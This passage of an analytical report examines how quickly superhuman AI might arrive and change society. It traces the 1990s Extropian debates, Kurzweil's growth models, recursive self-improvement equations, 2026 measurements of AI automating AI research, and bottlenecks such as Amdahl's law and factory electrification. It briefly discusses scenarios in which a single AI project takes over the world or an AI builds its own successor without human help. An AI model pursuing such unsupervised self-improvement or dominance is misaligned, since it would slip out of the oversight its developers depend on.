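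He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead of everyone else in every field, because it would lack the specialists it needed and would have to grow to include them. He guessed that the smallest group able to go on developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This is a good objection to the idea that a laboratory staffed by humans could get far ahead, but it is weaker against a superintelligence that can be its own chemist, lawyer and machinist. Sandberg made few assumptions about intelligence amplification, but thought it would greatly increase the rate of growth and might also help technology spread, so its effect on the gaps was not obvious.

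In his reply, Vinge expected differences between countries to matter less. He thought the world might instead have something like a "third-world" scattered through its cities, perhaps block by block, with acute social strains. He also argued that infrastructure was becoming "throw-away". In the past, advanced regions were often reluctant to scrap their existing infrastructure, which let poorer regions overtake them by starting with the latest equipment. Vinge thought new technologies would soon be so superior and so easy to install that adoption "will be forced", even where people had invested enormous sums in the old ones. He admitted that the owners might see this as an enormous disaster.

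Vinge finally gave a mechanism for the speed of social change: competition would force organisations to adopt the new technology. But he was discussing the next thirty years, which on his own forecast came mostly before superhuman intelligence, and he gave no example of infrastructure that people had discarded so easily. The argument is strongest for things that a customer can replace alone, such as an old telephone. It is weaker for things like sewers, which a city has to keep working while it replaces them.

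### What counts as progress

Hanson wanted Vinge to state his claim in a testable form. He wrote that most people would accept that our descendants could become very hard to imagine over a billion years, and that Vinge's view was radical because he expected this within a few years. Hanson read the simulation argument as a claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of processors, including brains. He then asked what measure of "progress" Vinge had in mind.

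If progress meant growth in world product, the usual measure among economists, Hanson saw two problems. Growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, though the speed of the human brain had not changed. And processors had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in growth. Even if faster processors led to faster progress, Vinge would still have to say how much faster.

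Hanson was open to the idea of explosive growth. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises a paper he had published that June, which describes two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to spend limits investment, while in the fast mode the only limit is the world's wealth. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in roughly 150 years, and asked what technology could bring it about sooner.

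Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, defended Vinge. In the selection of posts by Finney and colleagues, he argued that machines could run larger and more realistic simulations as well as faster ones, and that primitive machines might have no effect on growth until they passed some threshold. The computers of 1998 might add too little to the world's total brainpower to show up in growth figures. If computing power grew to millions of times humanity's, problem-solving ability might increase by a similar factor.

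Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their current rate, the economy would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. He had good reason to doubt it, because in the "month or two" of Vinge's 1993 essay, such an economy would grow by only 3 to 6 per cent, about as much as the world economy normally grows in one or two years. People would certainly notice this growth, but it would not throw away all the old rules.

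Finney then suggested that growth might be the wrong measure. The world has a large stock of existing technology, and people are naturally conservative, so new ideas could leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. The result might be what he called "social shear", in which some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He warned that shear strain "often resolves itself catastrophically".

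Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long been one limit on economic growth. This supports More. Suppose laboratories produce a hundred useful ideas a year and society can absorb twenty. If the laboratories become a thousand times more productive, society benefits from choosing the best twenty out of a hundred thousand, but it still absorbs only twenty. Hanson's reply does not resolve Finney's concern about the strain between people who adopt everything and people who adopt very little, because a society that has coped with a small gap may not cope with an enormous one.

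Yudkowsky objected to both of them the next day. He wrote that shear was "what we're seeing right now", and that an unstable system with positive feedback generally goes all the way to one side or the other. He argued that nanotechnology under the control of a superhuman mind would take over the whole world or none of it, not just the rich parts. That would leave no lasting gap between leaders and laggards, whereas Benford predicted that the people who race ahead would leave nearly everyone else untouched.

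In the same message he stated a condition that the simulation argument needs. All else being equal, he wrote, progress is obviously proportional to processor speed, but only if problem-solving is the main bottleneck or the tools that act on matter can work as fast as the processors. More denied that problem-solving was the main bottleneck, and his exception for nanotechnology and robotics covers much of the second possibility. The two men's views were much closer than their forecasts suggest. They disagreed about whether fast machinery would be available when needed and how much it would change human institutions.

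Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, showed how much the choice of measure could matter. He imagined humans dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest increase in gross national product. A novelist trying to set a story in that world would see a takeoff where Hanson's measure would show none.

By 11 September Hanson was complaining that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. He said he had asked about Vinge's version in particular to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge would not defend it, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Five days later, Hanson conceded with his "O.K. Uncle" and compared Vinge to Drexler, who had written extensively about nanotechnology but, as far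 as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his dramatic private opinions about how soon it would come and how fast things would then change.

Hanson was a little unfair to Vinge, who had offered the simulation argument, the claim about independent infrastructure and the prediction that new technology would force its own adoption. Together these are the beginnings of a case against More, but Vinge never combined them into one argument and gave no timescales for any of them. More's points about money, cooperation and organisations hardly come up in the published selection of fifteen posts. Finney, who was defending Vinge, came closest to them with his remark about existing technology and human conservatism.

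### More and Kurzweil in 2002

Four years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) debated how soon and how suddenly the change would come. More now distinguished three kinds of Singularity. The first was a "wall" beyond which nobody can predict anything. The second, which he associated with Moravec, was a runaway in which superintelligent AI immediately follows human-level AI and leaves people behind. The third was "Singularity as Surge", a historically brief but continuous passage from the human condition to a posthuman one, with different people at different stages at the same time.

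In 1998 More had predicted a surge *instead of* a Singularity. By 2002 he was describing the surge as a kind of Singularity, the kind he expected, probably around the middle of the century. This made it easier to agree with Kurzweil, but it hid the distinction More had drawn earlier. He gave a single date range, 2020 to 2100, for the whole surge, which included superintelligence, the end of ageing and a transformed society.

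Kurzweil's case rested on a model of computing. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

*V* = *aW*, and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which is exponential growth. If the resources devoted to computing also grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is proportional to *W*². Kurzweil dropped the constants and wrote d*W*/d*t* = *W*² + 1, which has the solution *W* = tan *t* and becomes infinite at *t* = π/2. He thought the difference between a wall and a surge depended on subtle assumptions like this one, and supposed that the real curve would stop just short of infinity.

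None of these equations has a term for how long a hospital or a ministry takes to change what it does. More objected that Kurzweil's curve might describe the development of new technologies very well, "but not necessarily their full implementation and effects". He wrote that steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to have widespread effects, and that fuel cells were only then becoming important, decades after their invention.

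More also had new evidence from his work with businesses. Projects to install customer relationship management software often failed even when the software worked, because companies planned badly and did not adapt their processes or their employees' incentives to it. He called such psychological and cultural factors "future shock absorbers", and argued that different parts of technology and society would advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". He had no formal model of how these factors would slow the transition, and guessed that they might delay it by two years or by twenty.

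Kurzweil replied that adoption times were shrinking along with everything else. He said that organisations that could not master change would not thrive, and he compared cultural resistance to stones in a stream that the water flows around. He agreed that different parts of society evolve at different rates, but denied that the slow ones hold back the fast ones. He pointed out that some people still ploughed with oxen, and that this had not appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors.

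The oxen example shows that a company at the frontier can advance technical capability without waiting for everybody else, but it supports More on the speed of social change. Microprocessors had been on sale for three decades, and the people ploughing with oxen were still living much as before. Slow parts of society can also hold back fast ones that depend on them, as a chip-maker depends on electricity, building permits and customers. Kurzweil's stream analogy works best where there is a way around the obstacle. His own example was the controversy over stem cells, which he said had pushed researchers towards methods that avoided embryos.

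More expected that psychology and culture would no longer slow the transition much once people understood minds and social processes well enough to adjust them, but he expected this only near the end. Kurzweil's model might therefore overstate early progress and understate progress in the last stages, when practice would catch up with technology. On this account, social change starts slowly and then speeds up sharply, so a long delay after the first superhuman machine would be poor evidence that the rest of the transition would be slow.

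The two men ended up close on dates, perhaps only about five years apart by Kurzweil's estimate. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, by holding a conversation that people could not tell from a human's, and the Singularity to follow some sixteen years later. He explained that passing the test would not immediately change human identity as profoundly as the Singularity would, and that biotechnology, nanotechnology and several other fields would need longer to mature. Kurzweil denied that slow developments hold back fast ones, yet he set his date for the Singularity late enough for the slower technologies to catch up.

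## How AI could pass from human-level to superhuman quickly

More's first assumption, that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, relies on a feedback loop. AI systems do some of the AI research by suggesting changes to how a model learns, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. That research yields a better system, which does the next round of research faster.

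Whether the rounds of improvement get shorter depends on how much faster each system works and how much more work the next improvement needs. Suppose the first round takes a year, and each round produces a system that does research one and a half times as fast as the one before. If every round needs the same amount of work, the second takes eight months and the third a little over five. If the work doubles each round, the second takes sixteen months and the third more than twenty-one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last. In this example, that happens if the work grows by a quarter each round, because the rounds then take twelve months, ten months and a little over eight.

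The loop produces a more capable system, so it can explain only how fast capability grows. In the fast-jump world, it explains the week from 1 to 8 March 2040 but not the thirty years that follow.

### Doublings that add up to four years

The Extropians were arguing about this loop two years before the debate on Vinge. Eugene Leitl, a member of the list, expected feedback to raise both the number of thinkers and the intelligence of each one over weeks to months. He thought this had no precedent. Hanson (1996) disagreed in *What is Intelligence?*, arguing that research improves education and better-educated people do better research. He wrote that this feedback "just doesn't explode as fast as you think possible."

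Hanson also asked why technology that raised intelligence should affect economic growth any differently from technology that improved transport or communication. Another member, Dan Clemmensen, answered that the crucial difference was feedback. He said a much more intelligent entity would invent products that rapidly changed the economy, but he called this "a side-effect". Clemmensen had thus separated the feedback loop from its economic consequences before More did, though he expected both to be fast. Hanson objected that half a century of computers had brought plenty of feedback and fairly steady growth. Clemmensen replied that computing had not yet reached critical mass, a claim that is hard to dispute without an estimate of how much computing would be enough.

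In November 1996 Yudkowsky wrote that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, and that "everything goes to infinity" as a result. Hanson replied that this depends on how quickly the task gets harder. It might get harder so fast that smarter beings take longer to make the next improvement, and he thought people knew far too little to rule that out. Yudkowsky answered with what he called "recursive Moore's Law":

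1. Computing power doubles every two years.
2. It doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of thinking time for the researchers.
3. So it becomes infinite four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence, because by then the researchers are themselves computers.

The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they get through their next two subjective years in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total is

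2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

For the first two years, an observer would see computers improve only at the usual Moore's Law rate. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as powerful as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains.

Yudkowsky believed the speedup described in this argument could outpace any increase in a task's difficulty, however steep. Hanson replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument for the two subjective years. The argument does depend almost entirely on step 2, which assumes that only researchers' thinking speed has ever limited the pace of chip development.

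Hanson returned to the example in September 1998, after Yudkowsky had included a longer version in his essay "Staring into the Singularity". In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, Hanson described it as the nearest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for "explosive economic growth". The series covers only the speed of computers and leaves out the economy, but the debate was about Vinge's transition, and Hanson was looking for an argument that would cover the whole transition.

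Hanson considered two ways to read the example. If the doubling time depends on all human thinking, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not fallen correspondingly. If it depends on the people who develop hardware, their numbers had risen for half a century without a proportionate effect. He doubted that doubling their number next year would halve the doubling time, but he had no figures and asked the list for some. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

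Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said that recursive Moore's Law did not describe a plausible situation, and that nothing justified assuming that the eighteen-month doublings would continue endlessly or that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. But he also called the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

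Damien Sullivan wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have built current chips without the previous ones. He expected this feedback loop to continue, but saw no reason why it should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

Hanson's other objection, in the same month's thread on going from human-level to superhuman AI, was that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement but try the easy, valuable ones first, so those that remain are harder. Yudkowsky's answer resembled his contrast between one-stage and two-stage cycles. He said evolution had optimised humans from outside, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would be optimising itself. The difference is real, but it does not make the remaining improvements easier to find.

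### The equation behind the argument

In his 1998 reply Yudkowsky also wrote that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far you have already gone. A simple equation expresses this:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵖ

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, d*I*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* determines how strongly current intelligence helps produce more. Dividing both sides by *I* gives the relative growth rate, *kI*ᵖ⁻¹, which is the percentage gain per year.

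If *p* is below 1, that percentage falls as *I* rises. The system keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* equals 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential, as in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If *p* is above 1, the percentage grows. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve on a graph becomes vertical at the end of that time. Real machines would reach physical limits before then, and the equation would no longer describe them.

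Each doubling takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the previous one. If the first takes two years, the rest go as follows:

| *p* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Vertical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 years | 4 years | 5.7 years | None |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | None |
| 1.2 | 2 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | After about 15 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | After 4 years |

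The bottom row is Yudkowsky's example.

Growth with a vertical limit does not necessarily produce a hard takeoff. If a superhuman system is a thousand times as capable as a human-level one, the transition takes about ten doublings. These take more than eleven years if *p* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes two years, but only ten months if *p* is exactly 1 and each doubling takes a month. The exponent determines the shape of the curve, but the length of the transition also depends on *k* and the size of the gap.

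A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues that exponential growth need not amount to an explosion. Its example is computing power, which grew by about 60 per cent a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, without fundamentally changing human existence. This is a fair observation about society, but a poor measure of how much the technology itself improved. By this standard, even a ten-billion-fold gain in intelligence could fail to count as an explosion if daily life stayed much the same.

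The equation also needs a unit for *I*, and nobody has a natural one. If one researcher measures intelligence on one scale and another uses its logarithm, the first may see exponential growth where the second sees linear growth. A claim about *p* therefore means little until somebody specifies what *I* measures.

### Where diminishing returns come in

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid part of this problem by starting from algorithmic efficiency. They define it by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method halves the computing needed, efficiency has doubled. They begin with a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which in slightly simplified notation is

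d*A*/d*t* = *L*ᵐ*A*¹⁻ⁿ

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *m* describes how well researchers work in parallel. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if *m* is 0.7, they make it only about 1.6 times as fast. The exponent *n* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *n* is 0, a fixed staff goes on improving efficiency by the same percentage every year, and if *n* is above 0, the percentage shrinks.

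If AI does the research and effective labour rises in proportion to *A*, replacing *L* with *A* gives growth proportional to *A* to the power 1 + *m* − *n*. That power is *p*, so the loop runs away only if *m* is greater than *n*. Hanson's objection about the number of hardware researchers implies a low *m*, and his objection about easy gains implies a high *n*. Yudkowsky's example requires *m* to be 1 and *n* to be 0, so both objections would have to be completely wrong. A more modest runaway requires less extreme values, since an *m* of 0.7 and an *n* of 0.5 would still give a *p* of 1.2.

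In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Bostrom called the point where the system starts to supply most of it the "crossover".

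If optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence after the crossover, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth (*p* = 1). Rising recalcitrance puts *p* below 1, and falling recalcitrance puts it above 1. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance helps sort arguments, since any claim about how fast capability grows has to concern one or the other. But it can't be used to predict anything by itself, because the only general way to measure recalcitrance is to see how much progress a given effort produces.

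### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the loop in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as a book. Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to develop a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the best improvements for itself until it is productive enough to take over the world. Hanson argued that tools have always helped people make better tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together unusually fast, but these bursts tend to run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the world's rate of growth. He would not believe that UberTool could take over the world this way, and he saw no reason to expect that a single AI project could.

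Yudkowsky answered that UberTool's engineers would still have ordinary human brains, however good their tools became. An AI that rewrites itself, by contrast, improves the system that makes the improvements. He expected such an AI either to soon run out of improvements it could find or to begin improving very rapidly. Progress at a comfortable human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

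Yudkowsky's argument is mathematically right over unlimited time, since only a *p* of exactly 1 gives steady growth for ever. It is less persuasive over the range from human-level to superhuman AI. If *p* is 0.9, the doubling time has doubled after ten doublings of capability, and if *p* is 1.1, it has halved. Both curves stay fairly close to an exponential while the system becomes a thousand times as capable, so more values of *p* would look like steady growth over this range than he suggested. Whether people would find the pace comfortable depends on *k*, which the argument does not specify.

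Hanson gave a further reason for doubt in a conversation recorded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016). He thought the human brain contains many different modules, several of which may take part in a single task. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. If a task passes through twenty modules that each take the same time, making one of them infinitely fast saves only 5 per cent of the total time. People who expect a hard takeoff tend to think that intelligence depends mostly on a few general learning methods, in which case a single discovery could improve all of a system's abilities at once.

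### Could software run away by itself?

The feedback loop could also run through hardware. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe one loop in which AI improves AI software, a second in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that adds chip production. They think the explosions involving chips might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, even if a software explosion never happened or soon reached a plateau.

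Software is the most likely source of a jump within weeks, because a laboratory can copy a better program onto the machines it already has, while new chips require factories. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of the transition for Open Philanthropy, based on computing power. He thought the step from AGI, or roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it down. In 2025 he and Thomas Houlden estimated that if AI fully automated AI research, the resulting software explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Both forecasts depend heavily on rough estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

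Computing power may also limit the software loop. A laboratory has to test new methods on real hardware, and some methods help only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect unless *T* also rises. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that past algorithmic progress helped more at large scales. They suggest this may be because researchers expected to have more computing power every year and so looked for such methods. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

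If AI is better at improving some parts of AI development than others, the feedback loop could also produce a burst of rapid progress that soon ends. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing at all, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. This applies Hanson's argument about modules to the training process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

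### What the measurements showed in 2026

By 2026 people were using "recursive self-improvement" for almost any version of the loop. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for a system that improves itself without people. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which two METR researchers worked on, instead uses "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI capability would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In the equation, this requires *p* to be above 1.

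Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether this was already happening, in three steps:

1. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort had both been tripling every year. On that assumption, doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.
2. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
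3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn at least double the effective research effort. This works out at about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with actual productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff had reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, but meeting the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. The researchers concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

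There are good reasons to think the 9 per cent is too high. The fourfold figure comes from people's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated, and labour is only part of what research needs. But the 15 per cent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If so, and if research effort only triples, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. Neither number is reliable enough to settle the question, because changing one input changes the answer. METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

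They know least about the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress. Laboratories have published relevant figures, mostly on how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how staff went from writing their own code, to using chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of that report, Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code by then, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding tool. The amount of code each engineer merged per day had risen roughly eightfold since 2024.

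Writing more code is different from finding better methods. One comparison came closer to measuring research judgement by having Claude and human researchers choose what to do next in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 chose better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The improvement is clear, but it does not show how much sooner the next model arrived as a result.

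OpenAI's spending has risen even more steeply. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, but spending is an input to the loop. If research effort rises sharply while algorithms keep improving at the old rate, the return on effort has fallen and the loop is weaker than it looked.

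METR tried to measure the output directly, using a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, and that most of this work went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000, but their contributions were small. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but an AI that takes over research at a leading laboratory would face the same difficulty.

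Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and further progress then depends on getting a taller robot. On this view, a new model might bring a burst of discoveries that soon ends, and a laboratory could mistake the burst for the start of runaway progress. A feedback loop could still develop if the discoveries within the model's reach were enough to build a more capable model.

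Laboratories may also gain from having many more workers. Hyperdimensional's 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AIs. Hanson imagined a similar experiment in 1700, asking whether a crowd of computer researchers could have sped up progress much. The answer now depends on how well AI researchers can divide the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

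Current progress is also a poor guide to the loop's strength because computing power has grown so quickly. The total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. With that much extra computing power, models would have improved quickly even if AI had contributed nothing to research. Investors could slow this improvement by no longer paying for chips, whereas a self-sustaining loop would continue.

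Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. These estimates are compatible because an AI could build its successor alone and still take as long as people would have. If ideas kept getting harder to find, the successor might take even longer to build the next one.

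Even a runaway loop of AI improving AI might be limited to the skills it uses. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, which they expect to be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and games. A system could become far better than any person at designing AI while remaining mediocre at running a hospital, unless its discoveries included a way to learn such things quickly. It would not yet be superintelligent by this report's definition, although its progress in AI research might already look like a hard takeoff.

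The same paper includes one way the wider world could affect the loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make the next system better. This can strengthen the feedback considerably, but it takes time for customers to buy, factories to build and power companies to connect new machines. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

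## How superhuman ability becomes social change, and what slows it

A superhuman system changes very little outside its data centre until people use it. Even if the system in the fast-jump world can diagnose illness better than any doctor, several other things have to happen before patients get healthier, and different people control each of them.

Somebody has to turn the ability into a product. For a hospital, that means connecting the system to patient records, finding out where it fails, deciding what it should show a nurse and settling who is liable when it is wrong. The speed of this stage depends on engineers and testers, and AI could do much of their work. The hospital then has to buy the product, and its decision depends on its annual budget, its contracts with existing suppliers and whether other hospitals report good results.

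When a hospital adopts a superhuman AI system, the staff will probably fit it into their old routine at first. Doctors will see patients in the same order and wait for the same weekly meeting, but with better advice on the screen. Larger gains come from reorganising the work around what the system can do. That takes trial and error, and some of the people who have to agree to it may lose status or their jobs. If the system finds twice as many early cancers, the hospital will also need more scanners and operating theatres, which take years to build. Laws about who may prescribe, insurers' rules and patients' habits have to change too, and some people who have trusted human doctors for sixty years may never want anything else.

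These stages overlap. A hospital, for example, can start building before the law has changed. But a stage that needs the result of another has to wait for it. The obstacles More listed in 1998, such as money, cooperation and slow organisations, come up at nearly every stage.

### What one slow step does to the rest

Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of a process a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent unchanged. A project that used to take ten years contained eight years of work that now takes 29 days, and two years of work that still takes two years. The whole project runs about 4.8 times faster. Even if the first part took no time at all, the project would still need two years, so it could never run more than five times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *k*, then

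overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers that split a task among several processors.

The unchanged work's share of the project's time has risen from a fifth to 96 per cent, so speeding up the fast part further saves little. Making that part a thousand times faster, instead of a hundred, saves another 26 days, while halving the slow part saves a year.

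The formula describes how long one project takes, not how many projects society can finish. If each medicine needs a two-year trial, a superhuman designer cannot get its first medicine to patients in less than two years. But it might have a thousand medicines in trials at once, if there were enough patients and clinics. Nothing would seem to change for two years, and then many new medicines could become available at about the same time.

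Economists have a version of this argument about cost. In the 1960s William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker now produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or musicians would leave for factory jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Activities that nobody can speed up take a growing share of spending. If a hospital spends £50 on tests and £50 on nursing for each patient, and AI makes the tests almost free, nursing becomes nearly the whole bill, which can't fall much below £50.

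How much an expensive input limits growth depends on how easily a cheap one can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements, and even an unlimited supply of one gives only a limited gain. At 1 or above, the limit disappears. Medical tests and nursing look like complements today, because more tests do not wash or feed a patient. A good nursing robot would be a substitute for nurses, so the limit would have to be recalculated.

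### Factories and electric motors

The standard historical case is the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) studied it when other economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison and Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and Edison's generating stations in New York and London date from 1881. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. David noted that an observer in 1900 was as distant in time from those inventions as his own readers were from the first memory chip and microprocessor.

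A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of the system. This achieved little. In the 1920s factories began to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor.

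Separate motors let owners lay out a factory in the order of the work. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes the older buildings as dark and dense, packed around their shafts, while the new ones could spread out and have windows. Machines also needed to run only when in use. This saved energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, thought the greater benefit was more output from the same capital and labour. A summary of David's paper, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, reports that productivity growth accelerated by five percentage points between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after the first power stations.

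Ignorance explains only some of the delay. David attributed much of it to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an old steam plant costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric plant would cost $70 a day to run plus $40 a day in loan repayments. The owner is right to keep the old plant until it wears out, even if he fully understands the new one. If the new plant cost only $20 a day to run, he would scrap the old one at once. Vinge assumed something like the second case when he predicted in 1998 that new technologies would be so superior that owners would have to adopt them.

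Applying the forty-year delay from this case to AI is risky. Electricity became cheaper and motors improved during those decades, so part of the wait was for better technology. Factories also needed wiring and new buildings, whereas a software company can send an update to millions of existing computers overnight. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system could help redesign a factory by drawing up the new layout, estimating the savings and training the staff. That would shorten the period of trial and error, although it would not make sound buildings wear out sooner.

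### What explosive growth would require

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Production needs many things, including land, raw materials, energy, specialised workers, places to put waste, access to advertising, courts and regulatory approval, so a technology that greatly improves one of them usually improves the final product only a little. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, he wrote, the short-term effect on the economy would be small, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it.

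Hanson also argued that spectacular opportunities do surprisingly little for growth. Few people hold a long-term right to a future project such as colonising the moon, so investors race to be first. They start as soon as the project promises an ordinary return, though everyone might gain more by waiting, and the race uses up the extra value. Growth therefore depends on the return on the worst project that anybody still funds. To raise that return, a technology has to improve almost every kind of investment.

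His model combines this with how people save. With his standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, it gives

*A* = (*p* − *n*) / (*i* − *s*)

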